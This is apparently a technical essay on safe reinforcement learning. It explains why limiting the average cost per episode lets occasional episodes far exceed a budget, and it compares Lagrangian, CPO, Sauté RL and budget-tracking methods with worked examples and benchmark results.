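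Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) met this difficulty in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* when they tried to turn an expected budget into limits on single steps. Their method gives each state an upper bound on the expected cost still to come. The step's expected cost plus the expected bound at the next state must not exceed the current bound, so the step's allowance is the amount by which the bound is expected to fall. They prove that some set of allowances reproduces the expected costs of the best policy, but add that it is generally unclear how to construct that set without already knowing the policy.

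In practice, Chow and colleagues start from a policy that is known to be safe and distribute the part of the budget that it leaves unused. In one version, each step gets the unused budget divided by the expected length of the episode. If the starting policy in the ten-step game passes on every prize, the unused budget is one hit and each step gets 0.1. This allowance is the same whichever prize is on show, so the improved policy earns only 1.9. Chow and colleagues prove that a related construction can include the best policy if the starting policy is close enough to it, but they acknowledge that this condition is hard to check because it requires estimating the distance to a policy that nobody has found yet.

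Satija and his co-authors don't set the amounts in advance. For each state, they estimate the expected cost on the way there and the expected cost from there on, and require the sum to stay within the budget. They estimate past costs with a "backward value function", which predicts the cost already incurred in the same way that an ordinary value function predicts the cost to come. They note that this test is generally stricter than the expected budget, so the final policy may fall short of the best one.

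The ten-step game shows how large the shortfall can be. When a large prize appears, an agent that takes every large prize incurs one hit at that step and expects 0.9 hits across the other nine. The total is 1.9, so the policy fails the test even though it averages exactly 1 hit per episode. Among policies that depend only on the step and the prize, the best one that passes takes each large prize with probability 10/19 and earns about 5.3 instead of 10.

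Averages are even less useful for a budget that must hold in every episode. The agent that takes the first large prize and then passes averages 0.1 hits at step 1, 0.09 at step 2 and 0.081 at step 3. Its average keeps falling by a tenth at each step because the agent is more and more likely to have used its hit already. Another agent could produce the same averages without keeping count, by taking a large prize with probability 1 at step 1, 0.9 at step 2, 0.81 at step 3 and so on. Both agents earn 6.5, but the agent that keeps count never takes more than one hit, while the other takes more than one in about 13% of episodes. Caps on the averages cannot permit one policy and forbid the other, because the two have equal averages at every step.

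The two-step example from McMahan and Zhu has the same feature. An agent that ignores the first cost and takes the reward half of the time has an average total cost of exactly B and earns x/2, as much as the agent that remembers the first cost. But in a quarter of episodes it incurs a cost of B twice.

### What can be applied at a single step

A designer who can't divide the budget can still influence each decision separately, for example by penalizing every hit. In both versions of the ten-step game, any penalty between 1 and 10 leads the agent to take the large prizes and leave the small ones, so the designer doesn't need to know which steps offer the large prizes.

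Another way is to compare the cost of an action with the remaining budget. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a threshold at each step from the remaining budget, the number of steps left and information about the current situation. A companion paper, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026), also requires the threshold to be a valid allocation of the remaining budget. Unlike a fixed share, such a threshold can change after every violation.

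Checking only whether the next step fits within the remaining budget can still fail when later hits are unavoidable. Suppose a character has one hit left and reaches a bridge with two fires on it and no way back. Stepping onto the bridge uses no hits and the first fire uses the last one, so both moves pass the check, but the character then has nothing left for the second fire. The agent must therefore test whether it can complete the episode within the budget before it steps onto the bridge. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) builds such a test into the model by adding the remaining budget to the state and restricting the agent to actions that are safe for that budget.

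## Holding the average episode to the budget

In the ten-step game, an expected budget of one hit lets the agent take every large prize and earn 10 per episode, instead of the 6.5 it earns when it must stop after the first. Episodes with no large prize offset the extra hits in episodes with two or more.

This exchange is reasonable when the same people bear the hits from all the episodes. Suppose a company runs 1,000 delivery robots, each robot's day is one episode of the game, and a hit is a scratch that the company's workshop repairs. If the robots take every large prize, the workshop repairs an average of 1,000 scratches a day, with a standard deviation of 30, so the number is between 940 and 1,060 on about 95% of days. Limiting each robot to one scratch a day would cut both the reward and the scratches by 35% and leave the workshop idle about a third of the time. The situation is different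 for a game character that dies at its second hit, because the same policy kills it in 26.4% of episodes, and having fewer hits in other episodes doesn't undo those deaths.

The expected budget is also mathematically convenient because E[C] has the same form as E[R]. Both are averages of a sum over steps, so a method that estimates or improves one can do the same for the other. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains that both are weighted sums of how often the agent takes each action in each state. For a small model with known probabilities, a designer can therefore find the best frequencies by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a weighted sum under limits on other weighted sums. The agent also doesn't need to remember its hits, because at least one of the best policies uses only the current state, which in the ten-step game means looking only at the prize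 on show.

### How the average became the standard

Much of the theory dates from the 1990s. In *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, Altman handled total expected costs with two linear programs and proved that they have the same optimal value under suitable conditions. But linear programming requires a table of states and transition probabilities, which nobody can write down for a walking robot with continuous joint angles.

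*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) brought the expected budget to neural networks. At each update, its algorithm, CPO, looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that are close to the current one and have an estimated expected cost within the budget. If the starting policy keeps to the budget, every later one should too, at least approximately.

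Achiam and colleagues prove that the expected cost after an update exceeds the budget by at most √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)². Here δ limits how far the policy may move, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest expected change in future cost that the new policy's choice of action causes in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε. They also describe a more cautious update that would never exceed the budget, but its steps are too small to be practical.

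Two years later, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. In *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) proposed constrained learning as the standard framework for safe exploration. Like Kushwaha and her co-authors, they objected to fixed penalties. They also observed that below a certain level of cost, further reductions usually make a system no safer in any useful sense, and a budget can mark that level. They mentioned chance constraints, tail limits and limits in each state as alternatives, but their own experiments limited the expected total cost to 25 over episodes of 1,000 steps, where each step with an unsafe interaction had a cost of 1.

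In those experiments, CPO was worse at keeping to the budget than the older Lagrangian method. Ray and colleagues measured how far each algorithm exceeded the budget as a percentage of how far PPO, which ignores the budget, exceeded it. Averaged over 18 tasks, the figure was 59% for CPO and 2 to 3% for two Lagrangian algorithms. But the Lagrangian algorithms earned only 24% and 33% of PPO's reward, while CPO earned 78%. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's excess to approximation errors.

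Both approaches are still in use. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a newer algorithm, describes CPO's expected-cost problem among related methods. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends Lagrangian methods for expected-cost limits but warns that they are not a hard safety filter, because a policy can exceed its limit while the multiplier is still adapting.

### Charging a price for each hit

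The Lagrangian method turns the budget into a price. It combines reward and cost in a single function,

L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ(E[C] − B),

where π is the policy and λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price in reward of one unit of cost. The policy should make L as large as possible, and the price, which is never negative, should make it as small as possible. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual procedure, which repeats three operations:

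1. The agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy, and the training program records the average cost Ĉ.
2. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, with rₜ − λcₜ in place of the reward at each step.
3. The program changes the price to max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − B)), where η is a small positive number that sets the speed of adjustment.

If the agent exceeds the budget on average, hits become more expensive in the next round. If it stays below, they become cheaper.

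Written out step by step, the function is

L(π, λ) = E[(r₁ − λc₁) + (r₂ − λc₂) + … + (rₙ − λcₙ)] + λB.

The same λ multiplies the cost at every step. The last term, λB, doesn't depend on the policy, so it doesn't affect what the agent does for a given λ. The program uses the budget only in the third operation, where it compares the budget with the average total of whole episodes. No step has a quota, and the number of hits at a step depends on how many opportunities there are worth the penalty.

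Roy and colleagues at the game company Ubisoft also tested how hard it is to set the right penalties by hand. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time and staying out of lava 99% of the time. They trained it under 49 combinations of fixed penalties, and only two produced an agent that met both requirements and did well at the task. After they added a requirement about energy, none of 343 combinations worked.

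The ten-step game needs only one price. Suppose the agent finds the best policy for each price before the program changes the price, and let η = 0.1. At a price of 0, the agent takes all ten prizes and goes nine hits over budget, so the price rises to 0.9. A small prize still brings a net reward of 0.1, so the agent again takes everything and the price rises to 1.8. Now only large prizes are worth a hit. The agent averages exactly one hit per episode, so the price stops changing.

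Any penalty between 1 and 10 has the same effect, but the program can miss this range if it adjusts the penalty too fast. With η = 2, the first update raises the penalty from 0 to 18. The agent then takes nothing, and the penalty falls by 2 at each update until it is below 10. Until then, the agent earns no reward, although its budget allows one hit per episode.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that replacing the limit with a penalty for each violation leaves the best achievable value unchanged, provided that some policy stays strictly below the budget. For any penalty, the largest value of L is an upper bound on the reward that a policy within the budget can earn, and the lowest of these bounds equals the best such reward. In the ten-step game, the bound is 19 at a penalty of 0 and 12 at a penalty of 12. At every penalty from 1 to 10, it is exactly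 10, the reward from taking every large prize.

But a price cannot make the agent more careful after a hit, because the agent gains 10 − λ from the next large prize whether it has taken three hits or none. About 7% of episodes contain three or more hits. The worst tenth of episodes consists of these and some of those with two hits, and its average, the tail cost, is about 2.85.

One remedy is to train with a lower expected budget. The worst tenth of episodes can't have a higher total cost than all the episodes together, so the tail cost is at most ten times the expected cost. An expected budget of 0.1 therefore guarantees a tail cost of at most 1. But the agent can then earn no more than 1 per episode, while an agent that counts its hits and stops after the first earns 6.5 with the same tail cost.

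### A budget of half a hit

Suppose the expected budget in the ten-step game is 0.5 hits. If the penalty per hit is between 1 and 10, the agent averages one hit, which exceeds the budget, and if the penalty is above 10, it takes no hits. At exactly 10, a large prize is worth the same as the penalty, so taking it and passing are equally good, and the penalty doesn't determine what the agent does. The agent can use the whole budget by taking each large prize with probability 1/2, which earns 5 on average.

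Because the agent knows the step number, it could also avoid the coin by taking large prizes only in the first five steps. In a game with a single step and a single prize, the agent must choose randomly to average 0.5 hits, since always taking the prize averages one hit and never taking it averages none.

The Lagrangian method has trouble with such cases. Let η = 2 and suppose the penalty per hit in the ten-step game has reached 9.5. The agent takes every large prize and exceeds the budget by 0.5, so the penalty rises to 10.5. The agent then takes nothing and stays 0.5 under the budget, so the penalty returns to 9.5. The average over many rounds is 0.5 hits, as required, but whenever training stops, the final policy averages either one hit or none. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows the same swings in a simulation with one state and two actions, when the penalty changes slowly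 and the policy quickly. With the speeds reversed, the policy settles at the right mixture, but only after many oscillations.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version for tasks that never end. If the penalty weights keep adjusting forever, the agent's long-run averages satisfy the limits with probability one and its reward is close to the best possible. But none of the individual policies along the way is guaranteed to be good. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another region, and no fixed set of weights ensures that it learns to do so. They solve this by making the weights part of the state and continuing to update them after training. In the ten-step game, the resulting agent would take every large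 prize in some episodes and none in others.

An agent needs little randomness. According to *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996), some optimal policies make at most as many random choices along any run as there are constraints. Here there is one budget, and a single coin toss before the episode is enough. The following policies all average 0.5 hits and earn 5, the most any policy can earn under this budget.

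| Policy | Tail cost (worst 10%) |
|---|---|
| Toss one coin per episode: take every large prize, or none | 2.4 |
| Toss a coin for each large prize | 2.0 |
| Take large prizes in the first five steps only | 1.9 |
| In about 77% of episodes take the first large prize only, otherwise none | 1.0 |

An expected budget gives the designer no reason to prefer the last policy to the first, even though the last never takes more than one hit per episode. To tell them apart, the designer has to look at the number of hits in individual episodes.

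### Average and worst-tenth costs in robot tasks

Reports on safe learning usually give only the average cost. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, also measured the tail. They used Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark with tasks like those of Safety Gym, and set a cost budget of 25 per episode of at most 1,000 steps. After training, they ran each policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten highest costs. They call a policy "tail-safe" if this average is at most 25, which is stricter than limiting the expected cost to 25 but still allows single episodes to exceed it.

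They began with five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks. In PointGoal1, a simple robot moves to a series of goals and should avoid hazard zones. PointGoal2 has more hazards, and in PointButton1 the robot must press the right buttons. Only PointGoal1 has results for all five algorithms.

| Task and algorithm | Training runs | Average reward | Average cost | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
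| PointGoal1, SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1, TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1, FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1, CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2, TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2, SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1, FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1, TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

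The tail costs are 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget, but most of them are weak evidence about expected budgets. In eight of the nine rows, training left the average cost above the limit of 25. Those policies had to fail the tail test too, because the average of the worst tenth of episodes can't be lower than the average of all episodes. A policy that respects the expected budget couldn't produce the highest tail costs, because an average of 25 allows a tail cost of at most 250.

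CPO on PointGoal1 is the exception. Its average cost of 19 is within the budget, but the worst tenth of its episodes account for nearly three quarters of all the cost. An expected budget permits this because it limits only the average. The same pattern appears in a later comparison on PointPush1, where the robot pushes a box to a goal. SAC-Lagrangian had an average cost of 8 and a tail cost of 76, while OQ-SAC, Tetteh and Fleming's own method, had an average cost of 20 and a tail cost of 204. In both cases, almost all of the cost fell in the worst tenth of episodes.

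In all three cases the robot also achieved very little, with average rewards of 2.9, 0.0 and −0.1. No robot in the navigation results did its task well, kept to the expected budget and still had a dangerous tail. The ten-step game proves that such policies exist, but these experiments don't show how common they are.

It is less clear why so many runs missed even the average. In Safety Gym, the Lagrangian algorithms came close to the same budget on similar tasks, while CPO exceeded it. Ray and colleagues trained their simple robots for ten million steps, while Tetteh and Fleming trained for one million, so training may have ended before the Lagrange multiplier settled in some of their runs. The software and settings also differed.

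### Stricter constraints on navigation

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the tail down with four kinds of stricter constraint, in 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1:

- In 13 runs, the agent learned to predict whether it could avoid violations from its current state. Typically, it pursued reward only where it predicted that it could, and elsewhere tried to reduce violations.
- In 4 runs, following Sauté RL, the agent saw the share of its budget that remained. The share started at 1 and fell by cₜ/25 after each step under a budget of 25. Once it was negative, a penalty replaced the task reward.
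- In 12 runs, the price depended on the worst recent episodes instead of the average, or on the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation.
- In 9 runs, the agent predicted a whole distribution of future costs for each action and paid for the expensive end of it.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalties grew stronger, the reward approached zero, while the tail cost on PointGoal1 stayed above roughly 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, where only the last two kinds were tried, the tail cost stayed between 200 and 420.

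These results are weaker than the number of runs suggests. Each configuration was run only once, so a bad result may be due to chance. Only 17 policies on PointGoal1, one of them trained without constraints, went through the standard evaluation of 100 episodes. Agents that saw their remaining budget were tested in four runs on one task. They could still exceed it, because the penalty discouraged further hits without blocking them. The runs show that this information and a penalty weren't enough on PointGoal1, but they don't show what a rule that blocks hits would do.

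The penalty weight in the third group was also based on very little data. It depended on the worst tenth of the ten most recent training episodes, which is a single episode, so one unlucky run could raise it sharply and a good stretch could lower it again.

### Where the tail came under control

The results were much better on four locomotion tasks, in which simulated animals and robots run forward and incur a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, and in four of five runs on Walker2d, where the fifth had a tail cost of 28.3. On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC had a tail cost of 0 and an average reward of 2,868. SAC-Lagrangian had a higher average reward on that task, 3,255, but its average cost was 308, so it missed the expected budget as well.

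OQ-SAC penalizes the high end of the predicted costs and steers exploration toward actions that might turn out well. Neither feature was necessary for tail safety. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, a version that penalized the average predicted cost was tail-safe in every run, and so was a version without the special exploration. Standard SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe in every run on Ant and Walker2d.

Training with a smaller expected budget, 10 or 5 instead of 25, also helped. SAC-Lagrangian then produced tail-safe policies on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and PPO-Lagrangian did so only on Hopper. Each setting was run once. A budget of 2.5 would have guaranteed a tail cost within 25 if training had met it. The successful runs didn't need to go that low, so on these tasks a designer can control the tail through the average with less sacrifice than in the ten-step game.

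Tetteh and Fleming argue that a method can control the tail when the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. An animal that runs just below the speed limit does so in every episode. Over 200 test episodes per task, OQ-SAC earned high rewards and stayed within the budget in all episodes on HalfCheetah and in 99.5% on Walker2d. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were both safe and rewarding. The hazards in navigation may lie where the robot has to go, in which case a higher penalty per hit mainly teaches it to stay away from the goal.

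The explanation fits the eight tasks, but every success was in locomotion and every failure in navigation, so any other difference between the two groups would fit as well. To separate these possibilities, Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1. With one, four and eight hazards, OQ-SAC's average reward stayed near 27, while its tail cost rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With sixteen, the reward fell to 6.8 and the tail cost reached 397. With two, the robot earned no reward and stayed within the budget in 94% of episodes, but the other 6% had costs high enough to bring the tail cost to 116.

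There was only one training run for each number of hazards, so the odd result for two may be due to chance. OQ-SAC also keeps its penalty fixed, here at 0.06 per unit of predicted cost, whether there is one hazard or sixteen, and its training doesn't use the budget of 25. With one hazard, 90% of its episodes were already within the budget and earned 28 on average, so a higher penalty might have made it tail-safe, but this comparison didn't include one.

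## Holding every episode to the budget by tracking what remains

A game character that dies at its second hit can't survive an extra hit in one episode by avoiding one in another. Similarly, McMahan and Zhu remark that a car can't run on expected or future fuel, so a route whose average fuel use fits the tank still leaves some drivers stranded. A budget that must hold in every episode therefore suits tasks in which exceeding the limit has irreversible consequences.

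An every-episode budget also makes a breach easy to prove. If B = 1, one logged episode with two hits is enough. The same episode doesn't prove that a policy broke an expected budget, which allows such episodes. In the ten-step game, an inspector would need about 350 episodes to tell an average of 1.1 hits from an average of 1. A clean record is weaker evidence, because a policy that stays within its budget in 100 test episodes may still exceed it in up to about 3% of all episodes, at 95% confidence.

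### How the best action depends on the remaining budget

With non-negative costs, an episode stays within B exactly when each cost is at most the remaining budget. McMahan and Zhu also allow negative costs, which represent refuelling. Checking only the final total is then not enough, because a car that runs out of fuel halfway never reaches the next filling station. They therefore require the running total to stay within B at every step, and call this an "anytime" constraint.

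The remaining budget determines which actions the agent may take, but not which are worth taking. In the ten-step game, an agent with one hit left may take any prize, so it has to compare the current prize with what the hit could earn later. We can calculate that later value by working backwards from the last step.

Let Vₖ be the average reward that the best policy can still earn with k steps to go and one hit left. Once the agent has used the hit, it can earn nothing more. At the last step it should take whatever appears, so V₁ = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. With two steps to go, it should take a large prize at once. If the prize is worth 1, it should pass, because keeping the hit for the last step is worth 1.9. This gives V₂ = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71. Keeping the hit is worth even more at earlier steps, so the same choice is right there too, and

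Vₖ = 1 + 0.9 Vₖ₋₁.

| Steps to go | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one remaining hit | 1.90 | 2.71 | 3.44 | 4.10 | 4.69 | 5.22 | 5.70 | 6.13 | 6.51 | 6.86 |

The best policy takes the first large prize, and takes a prize worth 1 only at the last step, if no large prize has appeared. It earns 6.86 on average and never takes more than one hit. The extra 0.35 over the earlier 6.5 comes from the 35% of episodes without a large prize, in which the agent now earns 1 instead of nothing.

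An agent that doesn't count its hits does much worse. If its choice depends only on the step number and the prize, and it sometimes takes a prize at step 2 and sometimes at step 7, then in some episodes it will take both and exceed the budget, because the prizes are independent. To guarantee at most one hit, it must pick a single step and pass at all the others, which earns 1.9. In McMahan and Zhu's two-step example, the loss from ignoring past costs can be arbitrarily large.

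The remaining budget matters even when it allows another hit. Suppose a prize worth 5 appears at step 1. An agent with one hit left should pass, because keeping the hit for the other nine steps is worth 6.51. An agent with two hits left should take the prize, because keeping the second hit adds only 3.03 to what the first can earn. The value of keeping a hit plays the same role as the multiplier in the Lagrangian method, except that it rises as the budget runs out and falls as the episode nears its end. An agent that still has its only hit at step 5 should take a prize worth 5, because keeping the hit is then worth only 4.69.

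The agent doesn't need to randomise either. McMahan and Zhu prove that for any randomised policy that keeps to the budget, some deterministic policy also keeps to it and earns at least as much reward. If the budget instead caps the expected number of hits at one half, the agent may have to randomise.

### Turning a damage budget into a ban

Standard learning algorithms choose actions from the current state, so they can use the remaining budget only if the state includes it. In 2021, Castellano and colleagues showed how to add it for damage that comes in whole units. The agent starts an episode with K equal to the number of permitted units, and K falls by 1 whenever damage occurs. They define a second damage signal that stays at 0 until K drops below zero. Keeping within the budget in the original task is the same as never triggering the second signal in the task with K added. They prove that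 if any policy can keep to the budget, one of the best policies needs only the original state and K to choose actions.

This conversion helps because a ban is simpler to learn than a trade-off. Castellano and colleagues use a "barrier function", a table with one entry for each combination of state and action. The entry is 0 if the agent can take that action and still be certain of avoiding all damage, and −∞ if it can't. An action gets −∞ if it may cause damage directly, or if it may lead to a state in which every action already has −∞. The table therefore marks the choice that made the damage unavoidable, even if the damage comes many steps later. For the character on the bridge with two fires, the first step onto the bridge gets −∞ if one hit remains and 0 if two remain.

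This table does not depend on rewards, so an agent can learn what is safe before it has a task. The average number of trials needed to find every unsafe entry is finite. The proven bound on that average grows with the number of entries, with the longest delay between an unsafe choice and its damage, and when some dangerous outcomes are rare.

Their experiments on sequential tasks test only a budget of zero. A simulated robot has to cross a square room without touching the walls or an obstacle in the middle. The agent with a barrier reached the goal in all 100 test runs at each stage of training shown, while an ordinary learning agent reached it in 49 of 100 after 20,000 episodes and again after 50,000. However, the comparison excludes the two million episodes the first agent had already used to learn its barrier.

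### Sauté RL

A table works for a small number of states but not for a robot with continuous joint angles. Sootla and colleagues applied the same idea to neural networks and to costs of any size. Sauté RL, whose name is short for "safety augmented", changes the environment and leaves the learning algorithm alone. It adds a number zₜ to what the agent observes, starting at B and following the rule

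zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ,

where γ is the discount factor for costs. All their experiments with the method set γ to 1, so zₜ is the plain remaining budget. In practice they divide it by B, so that every episode starts at 1. The second change is to the reward, which becomes

rₜ if zₜ ≥ 0, and −n if zₜ < 0.

The paper minimises a task cost instead of maximising a reward, so its signs are reversed. If the penalty n is infinite and the best policy in the changed task still has a finite value, that policy never exceeds the budget and earns the most of all policies that stay within it. For a finite n, the paper proves that the usual backward equation holds and that a best policy needs only the state and zₜ. As n grows, the best achievable value approaches the value with an infinite penalty.

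No computer can train an agent with an infinite penalty, and under a finite one the agent may still risk exceeding the budget if the reward is large enough. Suppose an action brings an extra reward of 20 but has a 1% chance of exceeding the budget, after which the penalties add up to 1,000. The expected penalty is 10, which is less than the extra reward, so the agent takes the risk. The guarantee of probability one therefore holds only in the limit of an infinite penalty, and we have to judge a trained agent by how often it exceeds the budget.

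The penalty at each step depends on the budget before that step, so a breach on the last step of an episode goes unpunished unless the designer checks the budget once more at the end. In the ten-step game, a second hit at step 10 would be such a breach. Endless tasks don't have this problem, because there is always a later step at which the penalty applies.

Most of their tests used small simulated machines. In one, a motor swings a pendulum upright. The pendulum incurs costs near a forbidden angle, and the budget is 30 per episode. They added the two changes to three standard algorithms, trained each one five times and tested every policy on 100 episodes. All the test episodes stayed within the budget. CPO and Lagrangian versions of the same algorithms exceeded it in some episodes.

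In a double pendulum task, the average cost was misleading even without random events. The Lagrangian agent and CPO learned to pursue reward from some starting positions and safety from others, so their average cost was acceptable, but the costs of individual episodes varied widely.

Sootla and his co-authors then removed each change in turn. Without the penalty, the double-pendulum agent behaved much like one without a budget. When it had the penalty but couldn't observe the remaining budget, it stayed far below the limit and did its task much worse. An agent that can't observe its remaining budget must keep a margin in every episode, even when it has used very little. On the single pendulum, hiding the remaining budget made little difference, because all episodes started in nearly the same position and used up the budget at nearly the same rate.

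Raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but some episodes went over again at 10,000 and 100,000, which Sootla and his co-authors attribute to numerical trouble when ordinary task costs lie between 0 and 1. The method was also less reliable on Safety Gym, where a few episodes exceeded the budget of 20. In a few others, the robot gave up much of its reward to stay safe, which lowered the average reward. The Lagrangian agent and CPO earned more reward on average there but regularly exceeded the budget.

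The budget is only the starting value of zₜ, so one policy can serve several budgets, such as when a character enters a level already hurt. Sootla and his co-authors took double-pendulum policies trained for a budget of 60 and tested them on budgets of 40 and 80. The policies performed about as well as ones trained for those budgets, though some episodes went over the limit. Policies trained with a random starting budget between 5 and 100 kept to the limits better.

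### Counting costs that take many values

One drawback of tracking the remaining budget is that the agent has more states to learn about. The increase is modest when the budget counts hits. The ten-step game has 20 combinations of step and prize, and with B = 1 the agent must also distinguish no hits from one, which makes 40 states. But if each of fifteen steps offers a different cost with many decimal places, and the agent may accept or refuse each, there can be 2¹⁵ = 32,768 different totals.

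McMahan and Zhu keep the list of totals as short as they can by building it forwards. The list for the first step contains only 0. The list for each later step contains the totals the agent could reach by taking only actions that keep it within the budget whatever they turn out to cost. They then solve the enlarged task backwards, as in the ten-step game, and prove that the result is the best policy under the budget. The forward list can include dead ends like the bridge, because they build it by checking only one step at a time, but the backward calculation rules these out. If the agent always has a free action, as it does in the ten-step game, there are no dead ends.

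Calculation time grows in proportion to the number of totals. Solving one problem exactly, with 15 steps and a budget of 15, took about a minute. The task includes the knapsack problem as a special case, so a method that is both exact and fast in every case is unlikely.

Rounding makes the calculation much faster. Suppose an episode has ten steps and the agent rounds each cost down to a multiple of 0.1, so that a cost of 0.57 counts as 0.5. It then undercounts by at most 0.1 per step and 1 per episode. Its policy earns at least as much as the best policy under the true budget B, but may exceed B by up to 1. A designer who can't accept any excess can run the same calculation with a budget of B − 1. The policy then stays within B, but its reward is only guaranteed to be at least the best possible under B − 1, which can be much lower. With a tolerance of 10% of the budget, McMahan and Zhu solved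 hundred-step tasks in about two seconds.

Keeping to several budgets at once is harder than keeping to one. McMahan and Zhu prove that with two or more budgets, it is NP-hard to find any policy that keeps to all of them, regardless of its reward. This is a worst-case result. If a robot can always stop without using any budget, stopping is a safe policy, and the only difficulty is finding a good one.

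### Tracking a budget for the average

The remaining budget can also guide an agent whose limit applies only on average, but then subtracting each cost as it occurs is no longer correct. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) explains why and offers a replacement. Its method, Budget-Conditioned Reachability, starts from a feasibility test. For each action a in state s, it estimates Q*(s, a), the lowest expected cost that any policy could achieve from there on, including the cost of a itself. The agent may take a only if Q*(s, a) is at most the tracked budget δ. When nothing is random and each cost is subtracted exactly, every policy that passes this test keeps to the budget, and every deterministic policy that keeps to the budget passes the test.

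The equivalence fails when outcomes are random. Suppose the expected budget is 1 violation and every episode begins with a coin toss. After heads, the agent commits two violations whatever it does. After tails, it can commit one violation for a reward or pass. The unavoidable violations already average 1 per episode, so the agent can meet the budget only by always passing after tails. But subtracting the violations so far from the budget leaves 1 after either result. After heads, no action fits the remaining budget because two violations are unavoidable. After tails, the optional violation fits, so the agent commits it. It then averages (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 violations per episode, which is over the budget.

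The replacement gives each outcome a different budget:

δ′ = V*(s′) + (δ − Q*(s, a)) / γ,

where V*(s′) is the lowest expected cost from the new state onwards. Each outcome receives what it can't avoid spending, plus an equal share of what the action left over. Without discounting, heads now gets 2 and tails gets 0, so the agent passes after tails and averages exactly 1. The paper proves that every policy that passes the test at each step keeps to the expected budget, as long as the budget covers the lowest achievable average cost. It makes no such promise for single episodes. In the coin example, half of them end with a cost of 2.

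An equal share isn't always the best use of what is left over. In the ten-step game, passing uses none of the budget, so V* is 0 everywhere and the formula reduces to a count of hits. An agent with an expected budget of one hit then takes at most one hit in every episode and earns 6.86, although the budget allows 10. *Beyond Hard Constraints* acknowledges that its rule can be stricter than the expected budget when outcomes are random. In its grid-world tests, the loss of reward was small and shrank as movement became less random.

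To permit the policy that earns 10, the tracked budget would have to depend on the prize. If the first prize is large, the agent needs an expected budget of 1.9 hits, one for this prize and 0.9 for the other nine steps. If the first prize is small, it needs only 0.9. These average to 1 because large prizes appear a tenth of the time. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, mention earlier methods that distribute a budget in this freer way, either through dynamic programming or by letting the policy choose. Distributing the budget can be difficult. If each possible outcome yields no reward until it receives a certain minimum budget, the designer faces the knapsack problem again in choosing which outcomes to give enough budget.

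Budget-Conditioned Reachability also gives a good answer to the objection about extra states. It learns offline, from a fixed set of recorded data. A known formula determines how the tracked budget changes, so the training program can attach many different budgets to the same recorded step and learn from each. Sootla and his co-authors had suggested in 2022 that known changes of this kind might reduce the amount of data needed. In tests on 38 standard offline tasks, the new method's average cost was within the budget on every task, and it beat four other budget-adjustable methods on 16.

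On PointButton1, the average cost was 79% of the budget, but the reported spread was 210%, so some evaluations must have gone far over budget.

One test used about two years of vessel tracks from the Singapore Strait. The simulation counted one violation whenever the ship came within 555 metres of another vessel. In crowded scenarios, the rate of close encounters was 30% for the recorded human captains and 26% for the learned policy, which reached its destination 88% of the time. A competing method, CCAC, had a rate of 11% but never reached its destination.

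### Charging only for the excess

Moghimi and Ávila Pires return to the every-episode budget and write it as a limit on an average. The limit applies to the excess, the part of the total cost that lies above B:

E[max(C − B, 0)] ≤ 0.

The excess is never negative, so requiring its average to be zero is equivalent to requiring P(C ≤ B) = 1, but the Lagrangian method can handle the condition on the average. The agent receives a penalty of λ for each unit of excess and no penalty for costs within the budget. It observes its undiscounted running total of costs and predicts the whole distribution of future rewards and costs, since an average cost isn't enough to estimate the excess. Training allows a small average excess above zero, because otherwise λ could rise but never fall.

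This objective differs from Sauté's in how it penalizes the agent after a breach. Under Sauté's formula, the agent receives −n at every later step, whatever it does. In the ten-step game with B = 1, an agent that takes a second hit at step 3 receives −n seven times, even if it takes none of the remaining prizes. If it takes the second hit at step 9, it receives −n only once. A penalty on the excess instead subtracts λ for each hit after the first, whenever it comes. This gives the agent a reason to avoid further hits after a breach, which matters when five hits are worse than two, but not when the character dies at its second hit.

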